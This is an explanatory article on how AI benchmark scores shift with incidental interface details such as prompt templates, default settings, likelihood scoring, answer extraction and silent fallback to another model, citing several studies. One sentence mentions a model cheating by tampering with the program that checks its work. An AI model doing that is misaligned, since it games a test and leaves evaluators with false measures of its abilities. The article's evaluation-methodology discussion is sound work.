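# Keeping AI evaluations from depending on incidental features of a model's interface

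## What an evaluation relies on when it talks to a model

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In the most common kind, a benchmark, an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, grades the replies and reports the share that are correct. People use these scores to compare models, decide whether a model is fit for release, and judge whether it needs special rules.

Outside evaluators rarely have a copy of the model they are testing. The company that serves the model (the provider) usually keeps it on its own machines and offers an API (application programming interface), through which the evaluator's program sends requests and receives replies in set formats. Many details of these exchanges have nothing to do with the model's ability, such as the order in which the parts of a reply arrive or the value of a setting left at its default. Test software comes to rely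 on such details anyway, mostly unintentionally. When a detail changes, the test may break, or the score may change even though the model's ability hasn't.

### One question on its way to a score

Consider an invented multiple-choice question: which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? The options, in order, are oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon. The question, its options and the key (nitrogen) make up the task. The harness is the software around the model: the prompts, any tools and memory, the loop that controls the exchange, and the code that reads and scores the answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used harness, lm-eval, handles a task in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. It loads the data, turns each question into a prompt, sends a request of a certain type, and processes the output into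 a score. At each step, somebody has to make a choice that the question about gases does not settle.

The prompt template is the fixed text into which the harness inserts the question. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the templates that four harnesses use for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. One labels the options (A) to (D) and ends with a prompt to think step by step. Two others use A) to D) and require a last line with "Answer:" followed by a letter, but only one of them includes an instruction to think step by step. The fourth requires only the letter of the chosen option. Some harnesses also add a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question.

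Putting letters in front of the answer options can decide a model's result. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. The model scored 72.4% when the harness showed only the question and compared the probabilities of the full answers. It scored 26.5%, roughly what guessing gives, when the harness listed the options under letters and compared the probabilities of the letters. The model's completions showed that it was not following the lettered format. Newer models are less sensitive to such changes. Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model, on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, the standard error of a single run is about three points, so that spread could be noise.

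The evaluator then sends a request, which contains the prompt and settings. Any setting the evaluator leaves out takes a default value. Temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), defaults to 0.0 in one of Epoch AI's four harnesses, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. The type of API can also affect scores. Many providers accept requests both in their own format and in one that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made standard. According to Epoch AI, the model developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between the two on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user.

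Some requests ask for probabilities instead of a written answer. The harness appends each candidate answer to the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The candidate answer with the highest sum of token log-probabilities counts as the model's choice. Each further token can only lower the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so some harnesses divide the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose "nitrogen" is one token with probability 0.3, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9. The sums are −1.20 and −1.71, so nitrogen wins. Dividing by the number of tokens leaves nitrogen at −1.20 but raises carbon dioxide to −0.86, so carbon dioxide wins even though the model hasn't changed.

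This method also relies on the provider to return the probabilities. Biderman and colleagues note that many APIs return none or greatly limit access to them, which forces evaluators to work from written answers. OpenAI lists them as an optional output that evaluators have to specify in the request.

The system that answers an evaluation's requests may include more than a language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may add hidden system prompts, filters, web search and undisclosed rules for picking tokens. Providers have also changed versions without announcing it. An evaluator who reports a score under a model's name assumes that the name referred to the same system throughout the run and will still do so next month. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers pin their applications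 to a dated model snapshot, because snapshots within one family can give different results.

The model's reply is a list of blocks, which can hold the answer's text, calls to tools, or data about the model's reasoning. In a simple case the list has one item and the text sits in its first part, so a programmer who looks at one reply will naturally write code that looks there. OpenAI's documentation warns that it is not safe to assume the text will always be in that position. Even without such code, users have received empty text. *GPT-5-Mini Responses API Empty Output Text Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a call that succeeded but returned an empty string because the reply held a reasoning item and no message. A commenter in another thread, *Gpt-5-mini models return empty output_text in the Responses API*, attributes the problem to a token limit too low for the model to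 finish reasoning, or to a parser that expects a single item.

When a reply contains the answer, such as "nitrogen" or "B", the harness still has to find it. The scorer, the part of the harness that decides whether a reply is correct, usually searches with a regular expression, a pattern such as "the word Answer, then a colon, then a capital letter". It then records a one or a zero, and the harness averages these scores over all the questions. The pattern relies on where models put their answers and how they phrase them, so it favours models that happen to write in the style its author had in mind. Biderman and colleagues add that without the extraction code or the raw replies, an outsider can hardly distinguish following the format from answering correctly.

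### The contract and everything outside it

An interface feature is anything the harness can observe or set when it talks to the model. Some features are part of the contract, which is the behaviour that the interface's owner has documented and promises to keep. A feature is incidental if it is outside the contract and the test is not meant to measure it. Examples are the position of the text in OpenAI's list of blocks and, in a test of knowledge about gases, the phrase that introduces the answer.

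A configuration is one complete set of harness choices used to produce a score. Epoch AI's four harnesses contain four templates and three default temperatures. Combining these with the choice of whether to include a system message gives 24 configurations for the same 198 questions. Researchers have run twelve models under 26 configurations to measure how much the scores change.

Hyrum's law holds that once an API has enough users, each observable behaviour of the system will have somebody who depends on it, regardless of the contract. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, formulated the law after seeing even very simple changes to a code library cause failures in distant systems, and Titus Winters named it. Such dependence grows gradually, and users generally do not notice it. For example, an interface may have no guaranteed speed, but its users will still come to expect the speed they have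 had so far.

Evaluators are more exposed to interface changes than most of a provider's customers, even though they are few and Hyrum's law is about interfaces with many users. An evaluator who wants to compare this year's model with last year's has a reason to leave the harness alone, so old assumptions stay in the code while the interface changes. A test score is also sensitive to things the harness never refers to. An ordinary program breaks when a behaviour it uses changes, but a score sums up how the model behaved under one configuration, so a new default or a rewritten system prompt can shift it. Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from engineering practice, and it doesn't help evaluators find out which features a particular test depends on. They often learn that only when something goes wrong.

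### Crashes, wrong scores and wrong systems

A crash is the mildest failure. Suppose the harness reads the text of the first block, and the provider starts putting a reasoning block in front. The first block now has no text, so the program stops with an error and the question about gases gets no score.

Suppose the blocks arrive as before, and the scorer takes the first standalone capital letter as the model's answer. For months the model has replied "B". After an update it replies, "A common guess is oxygen, but the answer is B." The scorer extracts "A" and marks the answer wrong, and the run finishes normally. If the model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly but phrases 40 of those answers in the new way, it scores 60% instead of 80%.

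Something similar happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face. In July 2024, the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Meta's large model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on the hard mathematics test. Another user, SandInTheDunes, later raised a similar doubt about another model in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The maintainers replied that both families of instruction-tuned models failed to follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face called its mathematics scoring broken and announced that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

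A score can also be correct but belong to a different model from the one named in the report. Suppose the evaluator sends the question to a new model, a safety filter wrongly flags it as a question about poison gas and blocks it, and an older model answers "B" instead. The scorer correctly records a one, but the evaluator publishes the result under the new model's name.

Current tools make this substitution easy. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several of the company's Claude models include classifiers that can decline a request, and that another Claude model can usually answer it. Inspect, the evaluation harness built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets an evaluator name Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Claude Fable 5. The evaluator has to request the fallback, but a reader who sees only "Claude Fable 5" beside the score won't know that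 Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the questions. Settings can also be lost before they reach the model. Epoch AI found that requests for gpt-oss sent through the intermediary OpenRouter reached one provider, Amazon Bedrock, without the correct reasoning-effort setting. Performance was the same at all three effort levels, and a score labelled "high effort" would have been mislabelled.

A wrong score does more harm than a crash because it looks like any other score, whereas a crash delays the evaluator by some hours but leaves an error message and no score to report. Running more questions does not help, since that only narrows the error bars around the wrong value. The error can also change how models rank, because it affects those whose phrasing differs from what the scorer expects. Llama's score of 2.72 drew attention because it was absurd, but a fall from 80 to 70 would probably have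 passed for a weakness of the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, a scorer that misses correct answers also makes the model look safer than it is.

Harnesses can turn a crash into a wrong score by catching the error and recording a zero. Epoch AI did this deliberately when comparing providers, after up to three retries per question, because it was studying the providers' faults. For the results it normally publishes, it makes sure that no errors remain, except in pathological cases. Refusals can also lead to wrong scores. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal can arrive as an error code, as a reply with a special stop reason, or as ordinary text in which the model declines. A careless harness is likely to halt only on the error code, and can pass the other two to the scorer as if they were attempts at the question.

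An evaluator can usually find a scoring error by rereading the replies, but can't detect a substituted model this way because the replies are correct. Detecting a substitution requires a record of which system answered and with what settings.

A score can also be misleading if a developer trains the model to do well on the benchmark. Biderman and colleagues, for example, report that people tuned models to the separator tokens in the Open LLM Leaderboard's prompts. A model can also get a misleading score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its work.

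### When the same feature is incidental and essential

Whether a feature is incidental depends on what the test is meant to measure, so the same feature can be incidental for one claim and essential for another. Memory between turns is especially hard to classify. At step twenty of a long task, the model might still have the full record, a summary, or only the last few moves, and the API partly determines which. If a developer continues a conversation by referring to the previous response, OpenAI does not carry over instructions that the developer set for earlier turns through a separate parameter. If OpenAI stores nothing between requests, the model can reuse its earlier reasoning only if the harness requests that reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back.

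Whether a model's access to its earlier reasoning is incidental depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Some models may solve a long puzzle when that reasoning stays available and fail when it does not. If the test is meant to show that a model can work out the puzzle's rules from what it has observed, a failure caused by lost notes is a fault in the test. But memory is part of the product when the claim is that a particular product can work unattended for a day, and a test without it measures something that no customer uses. Agent tests have a model act in software over many steps. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, similarly treats the browsers, databases and reset procedures in these tests as part of the measured system.

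Comparing two models is harder still, because a memory scheme given to both may suit one of them better. Giving each model its own scheme shows more of what each can do, but leaves it unclear how much of the difference comes from the harness, the agent software around the model. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and the leading commercial products to measure what the best systems can do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Memory settings also make models hard to compare on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Evaluators have to decide what claim a score will support before they decide which features to hold fixed.

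## Twelve models under 26 test configurations

In a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the order of the options, the style of their labels and the way the harness reads the answer are incidental. They should not affect whether a more knowledgeable model outscores a less knowledgeable one, but public evidence has shown since 2023 that they often do.

### Three programs for one benchmark

MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run the test: the original code from the benchmark's creators, Stanford's evaluation suite HELM, and lm-eval, which the leaderboard used. The prompts differed only in small details,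 such as an extra space or the word "Choices:", but the programs scored the answers in quite different ways. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM had the model write its answer and gave a point only for the right letter. lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, each letter together with its text.

LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with lm-eval. It beat Falcon-40B with the original code and HELM, but lost with lm-eval, where Falcon scored 52.7%. Volunteers rewrote lm-eval's version of the test to match the original, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard. This made the scores comparable but did not settle which way of reading a model's answers is best. Hugging Face pointed out that comparing only the four answer letters may help weak models too much, because a model that would have written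 something else can still be marked correct.

For closed models, the provider's API often determines how answers can be scored. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) did not use token probabilities because some APIs, such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, do not return them. Instead, they had every model write the letter of its answer. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they told it to give only a letter. Of the 25 models they tested, all eight closed ones scored lower than their developers had reported, by up to 5.0 points, while 16 of the 17 open ones scored within two points of their reported results.

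Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested how such choices affect the rankings of 11 open models on MMLU. Small changes moved a model by up to eight places. Many of the models favoured particular answer positions. Llama2-7b normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when the correct answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. Other edits, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, in which the prompt lists all the options but the harness compares the probabilities of their texts rather than their letters. This reduced the models' position bias, but rankings still moved.

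### The fragility grid

A change in the total score doesn't show which questions caused it, or whether those questions are the ones that separate one model from the next. To find out, Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, recorded every answer separately. The twelve models are open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, trained to follow instructions, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations, which gives about 1.15 million results, each a one or a zero. MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) supplied 1,000 questions each, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, supplied 679. Parupudi calls the table of results the fragility grid.

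In 24 of the configurations, the model writes its answer. These configurations combine six orders of the options with four formats: letters with full stops, letters in brackets, digits, and a longer instruction with lettered options. Decoding is greedy (the model always takes the most probable next token), so random sampling cannot explain a changed answer. The model may write at most eight tokens, which the harness searches for a standalone letter from A to D or a digit from 1 to 4. If it finds neither, it marks the answer wrong.

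The other two configurations use likelihood scoring. The prompt contains a question, such as the one about atmospheric gases, followed by "Answer:", and leaves the options out. The two versions differ only in whether "Question:" comes first. The harness picks the option with the highest log-probability per token, the length-adjusted method that ranked "carbon dioxide" above "nitrogen" in the earlier example. Because the options never appear together in a prompt, their order cannot matter, so the two prompts add two configurations instead of twelve.

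One configuration serves as the reference: plain letters, original order, written answer. It produces the leaderboard against which Parupudi compares the rest.

### The measures on a small example

For a given model, an item is robust-correct if the model gets it right under every configuration, robust-wrong if the model gets it wrong under every configuration, and config-fragile if the result varies between configurations. The table below uses invented data for two models, five items and three configurations, with 1 for a correct answer.

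| Item | X, letters (reference) | X, digits | X, likelihood | Y, letters (reference) | Y, digits | Y, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

X scores higher than Y under letters and digits, and Y scores higher under likelihood. A model's accuracy band runs from its robust accuracy (the share of items it gets right under all configurations) to its optimistic accuracy (the share it gets right under at least one). X gets items 1 and 2 right under every configuration and every item right under at least one, so its band runs from 40% to 100%. Y's band runs from 20% to 80%. A band can be wider than the range of scores the individual configurations produce. X's band reaches 100%, for example, but no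 configuration gives X more than 80%.

The fragile share of a gap is the fraction of one model's lead that comes from items on which at least one of the two models is fragile. Under the reference configuration, X leads by two points, four to two. It gains one of those points on items 1 and 2, which are stable for both models. On items 3 to 5, it gains two points and loses one, for a net gain of one. The fragile items therefore supply one of the two points, so the fragile share is 50%.

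### Which model comes first

gemma4-31b leads the reference leaderboard with 88.0%. Its score ranges from 31% to 89% over the 26 configurations, and its accuracy band from 4% to 98%. The steadiest model, mixtral-8x7b, still moves by 18.5 points. On average, 85% of the answers for which a model gets credit under the reference turn wrong under at least one other configuration.

Four of the twelve models rank first in at least one configuration. gemma4-31b wins 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 items, and qwen3-14b wins eight by a median of 98.5. llama3.3-70b wins one by a single item and mixtral-8x7b wins one by three items, both under likelihood scoring. Parupudi treats the order in those two configurations as a matter of chance and bases the argument on the other 24. Without the TruthfulQA benchmark, the number of models that rank first falls to three.

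Whether gemma4-31b or qwen3-14b scores higher depends largely on the labels. gemma4-31b wins all twelve configurations with plain or bracketed letters, by at least 158 items, while qwen3-14b wins all six with digits, by at least 91. Chance in the choice of questions doesn't explain either margin, and an evaluator could use either kind of label without thinking about the choice.

Parupudi calls the configurations equally defensible, but the models score much lower in some than in others. With digits in the original order, the best of the twelve scores 62.7%, while gemma4-31b scores 88.0% with letters. An evaluator who saw every model do worse would probably read some replies and then repair the format or drop it. The result shows the risk of running a single configuration with nothing to compare it to. It is weaker evidence that careful evaluators would rank different models first.

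### How much of a lead is fragile

Parupudi compares the eleven pairs of models that are adjacent on the leaderboard. Ten pairs have a score gap under the reference configuration, and fragile items account for 95.7% of that gap on average. On the items that are stable for both models, five of the eleven pairs have identical results and four differ on exactly one item. In the other two pairs, each model gets some items right that the other gets wrong, but their scores are equal. All ten gaps meet Parupudi's definition of a "manufactured" order, one that exists on the full set of items but vanishes on the stable ones.

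Some of this follows from the definitions. An item leaves the stable set as soon as one of its 26 results changes, so adding a configuration can never enlarge the set. If a model gets a question right with probability 0.95 under each configuration, independently, it gets it right under all 26 with probability 0.95²⁶, or about 0.26. Real configurations are not independent and the true loss is smaller, but a robust accuracy of 20% still depends as much on the size of the grid as on the model. Parupudi concedes that a narrower grid would leave more stable items, which might separate some of the pairs.

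The stable sets contain only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items, about 4% on average. If a gap were spread evenly over the whole benchmark, about 96% of it would fall on fragile items, which is almost exactly the figure Parupudi reports. The paper also gives a pooled figure of 99.7%, in which large gaps count for more. An even spread doesn't fully explain this higher figure. The ten gaps add up to roughly 1,220 items, and an even spread would put about 50 of those on stable items, but only four are there.

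But a disagreement counts as stable only if one model is right under all 26 configurations and the other is wrong under all 26. A model that always answers "A", whatever the question, would be right at least once on every question, because Parupudi's six orders put each of the four options in the top slot at least once. Every question would therefore count as fragile, and so would the entire lead of a model that always answered correctly. On this measure, ordinary ignorance looks like fragility, since only a firm misconception counts as robustly wrong.

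Parupudi responds to the related worry that fragile items might simply be hard ones by pointing out that items a model gets wrong under every configuration count as robust. This addresses questions a model consistently gets wrong, but not questions on which it guesses.

The same table of results contains a more telling measure, the number of configurations in which the lower-ranked model of a pair overtakes the higher-ranked one.

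| Pair (higher, lower) | Gap in points | Fragile share | Items stable for both | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b, llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 99.4% | 75 | 8 |
| gemma4-12b, qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 66.7% | 158 | 21 |
| qwen3-32b, qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 100% | 72 | 1 |
| llama3.1-8b, mixtral-8x7b | 1.3 | 100% | 336 | 19 |
| mixtral-8x7b, llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 100% | 230 | 0 |

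The last pair has a fragile share of 100%, but mixtral-8x7b beats llama3.2-3b under all 26 configurations, so it is hard to see how the harness could have produced that order. The pair with the lowest fragile share, gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, swaps places in 21 of the 26. Those two models are three items apart under the reference.

Counting reversals gives a less sweeping but sound result. A typical configuration reverses the order of about 29% of the 66 possible pairs of models relative to the reference. Leads of about one point mean little across these configurations, and even leads of about five points can reverse in a third or more of them. Parupudi recommends comparing two models only on their jointly stable items, but that would discard 91% to 98% of the benchmark and nearly always produce a tie. Reporting how often an order holds, or averaging over several formats, would use all the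 data.

### Benchmarks cut to their most discriminating items

Running thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers have looked for small subsets, often of about 100 questions, that rank models in the same order as the full set. They select questions by discrimination, which measures how closely success on a question correlates with overall score. Parupudi computes it as the correlation, across the twelve models, between answering the question correctly and total accuracy, both under the reference configuration.

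The selection drops questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because they cannot separate the models. It keeps questions that the strong models answer correctly and the weak ones miss. The weak models are mostly unsure of these, so a new order or label can change their answers. The 100 most discriminating items are fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for the whole benchmark. The correlation between discrimination and fragility is 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.30.

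The practical damage is harder to determine. On random subsets of 100 items, an average of 5.1 models reach first place under some configuration, compared with four on the full set. On the 100 most discriminating items, the average is 5.7. Most of the added instability thus comes from using fewer questions rather than from selecting the discriminating ones. Discrimination is also a coarse measure with only twelve models. At the cutoff, 102 items tie, so 64 of the 100 places have to be filled at random. Parupudi acknowledges this and bases the claim on the correlation.

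The effect may be impossible to avoid entirely. A benchmark separates models through questions that some of them can't answer reliably, and incidental features have the most influence on the answers to those questions. A compressed benchmark can still be useful, but researchers have usually validated theirs under one fixed harness, which doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under another.

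### Scoring method, format and option order

Parupudi compares the three kinds of change by varying one at a time and counting the items that a model gets right under every variant. Average accuracy is 0.75 under the reference configuration. It falls to 0.60 when a model has to answer an item correctly in all six option orders, to 0.40 when it has to do so in all four formats, and to 0.31 when it has to do so under both written-answer and likelihood scoring. Changing the scoring method lowers accuracy the most for nine of the twelve models, even though it involves only three configurations, compared with six for option order, and so gives a model fewer chances to get an item wrong.

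Option order strongly affected the models of 2023, but it has become a smaller problem for large models. The accuracy of gemma4-31b falls from 0.88 to 0.80 when the model must answer a question correctly in all six orders to get credit. The smallest model in the grid, llama3.2-3b, still loses nearly half of its accuracy, falling from 0.55 to 0.29.

The figure for scoring needs more care because the switch changes how the harness reads the answer and also removes the options from the prompt. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without them. Even on a clear question, a model may put most of its probability on a wording that is not among the options, such as "N₂" for nitrogen, so the harness compares only the small probabilities left for the options. Hybrid scoring, which Alzahrani and colleagues recommend, would separate the two changes because it shows the options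 and still compares probabilities, but Parupudi's grid does not include it.

Hiding the options made sense for the models that evaluators first tested this way. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, an open standard for running such benchmarks, call the form "unnatural" but say that smaller base models, which have had no training in following instructions, require it. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, where they looked for the set-up that best tracks a model's progress during training. For base models with 2 billion parameters, hiding the options won 76% of its comparisons with other forms, and lettered options won 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. They treat the shift as only suggestive because they had just three models of the larger size.

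All of Parupudi's models follow instructions, and most are larger than that. Parupudi defends likelihood scoring on the grounds that it is the default in widely used evaluation code. People will therefore get such scores, perhaps without knowing it, and should at least disclose the scoring method. But being the default doesn't show that likelihood scoring with hidden options measures the same thing as a written answer. Parupudi accepts that a reader who rejects the method for chat models would drop two configurations and see a smaller effect. Only two models would then ever rank first.

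Mixing scoring methods makes model rankings less stable on some benchmarks, but a good deal of instability remains without it. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusal. They varied the prompt, the number of worked examples, the sampling and the scoring method (written answers or likelihood). For each pair of models, they calculated the share of configurations that reversed the more common order. On TruthfulQA, the highest share for any pair was 47.9% with both scoring methods included and 36.1% with written answers alone. No pair reversed with likelihood alone, though only 12 configurations used it. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, written answers alone produced all six possible rankings of the three models.

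Li and colleagues also ran one model in lm-eval, HELM and Inspect. Its scores differed between these programs by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. As in the MMLU dispute, each program scored something different under the same benchmark name.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the strongest current systems. Parupudi's paper is a single-author preprint and covers no closed models, because their providers would not allow a controlled grid of this kind. Parupudi makes no claim about the size of the effect in those models. The eight-token limit also prevents models from reasoning before they answer, and gpt-oss, which does reason first, varied by only about six points in Epoch AI's test. Parupudi has released all the individual results and the code, so readers who object to some of the configurations can remove them and recompute every figure in seconds.

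Those records could also help explain why scores collapse under digits. In the original option order, gemma4-31b loses at least 27 points when digits replace letters, a drop that missing knowledge can hardly explain. The model may be bad at matching options to numbers, or it may start its reply with a sentence and not reach a digit within the first eight tokens, in which case the harness marks it wrong regardless of the answer that would have followed. The released files count the unreadable replies for each item, but Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. Until someone does that, some of the fragility that the grid attributes to models may come from strict scoring.

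## When the scorer misreads correct answers

A scorer can make a model look sensitive to format when the model has only changed its phrasing. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity disappears when a language model grades the replies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks. Four models were small and open (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), and three were closed (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three ask for free-form answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

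### Twelve templates and a model as judge

Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates. One multiple-choice template specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option" plus a letter, while another numbers the options and ends with "Response:". The researchers scored each model under every template twice, once by a fixed rule and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and marks only whether the reply matches the correct answer.

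They measured sensitivity by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the templates. To see whether models kept their order, they computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates and averaged the results:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. With four models, identical rankings give a value of 1, and swapping two adjacent models lowers it to 0.8.

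Under the fixed rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. The older Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to newer models. Its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

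On the multiple-choice tests, the fixed rule is likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores any written reply. If a template asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", a model that follows the instruction puts most of its probability on "I", and the harness compares the small probabilities left for the options. That probably explains some of Gemma-2's collapse. Like Parupudi's fragility grid, the multiple-choice comparison therefore changes both what the harness scores and how strictly it scores it. The result is strong evidence against likelihood scoring with varied templates, but weaker evidence about scorers that search a written reply for a letter.

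The free-answer tests isolate the scorer's effect better, since both methods grade written text. NarrativeQA's fixed rule counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". The judge made rankings more consistent on NarrativeQA too, but it made no difference on MATH, where rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 under both the judge and the fixed rule. MATH's rule extracts the expression the model marked as its answer, simplifies it with algebra software and checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one.

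A well-built rule can score as accurately as a judge when answers have a precise form, and it is cheaper to run. But it still depends on the model giving its answer in the expected form, which Llama-3.1-70B failed to do on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### The sensitivity that remains

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported sensitivity to how evaluators score replies, and less of it to the models themselves. Their own data limit that claim. Three students graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The replies came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others.

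| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rule | Rank correlation, judge (same models) | Questions with unchanged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

On GPQA Diamond, the four open models still change places often under the judge. Human graders also found that Gemma-2's correctness changed on nearly half the questions, so the scorer can't be responsible for those changes. Gemma-2 is a small model and the questions are very hard, so it was probably guessing on many of them, and a guess can change with any new wording. The rank correlation rises to 0.90 when the three closed models are included, but this doesn't show that any model became steadier, because adding models of clearly different strength makes a ranking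 more stable even if the original four keep swapping.

The human grades also show that a model's overall score can stay steady while the correctness of its individual answers changes. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy as scored by the judge hardly moved, yet its correctness varied on 14% of the sampled questions, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. A stable total is enough for a leaderboard, but not for checking whether a model can answer a particular question, such as one about a dangerous procedure.

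*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that some of the sensitivity to format comes from the models. Liu and colleagues rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved only 12% of the test items in all four forms. After training on all four, it solved nearly 20%. A similar amount of extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left the figure largely unchanged. These rewrites change more than the template. An open question offers no options to eliminate, so some of the inconsistency reflects a harder task. But Liu and colleagues graded the models the same way before and after training, so the improvement must come from the model.

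### Lost answers in cybersecurity tests

A better scorer can recover an answer only if the model gave one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. It lists 15 types of failure, from wrong answer keys to inconsistent averages. The table shows six that either keep correct answers from counting or distort the total.

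| Failure | Benchmark | Models affected | Largest effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models copy or stumble over a placeholder in the prompt | CyberMetric | 4 of 10 | 90.9 points behind other models | Replace the placeholder and collect new replies |
| Instructions conflict with the question | SecEval | 8 of 10 | One letter on 33% of the questions that need several | Align the wording and decide on partial credit |
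| Extractor takes the first letter it meets | SECURE | 1 of 10 | 48 points behind other models | Look for the final answer |
| A line break ends the reply | RedSage-Bench | 1 of 10 | 85.9 points lost | Let the model finish |
| Token limit is below the API's minimum | SecEval | 1 of 10 | 81.1 points lost | Raise the limit |
| Total leaves out unreadable replies | CTI-Bench and two others | Varies by task | 99.8 points gained | Count every question |

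CyberMetric's prompt tells models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in cybersecurity, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%, while the median of the unaffected models was 91.9%. Two more specialised models mostly returned nothing or continued the instructions. None of the rejected replies contained an answer, so no scorer could have marked them correct. Without the placeholder, all four models gave valid replies. They scored between 85% and 95% in the auditors' standardised harness, although that harness also changed other settings.

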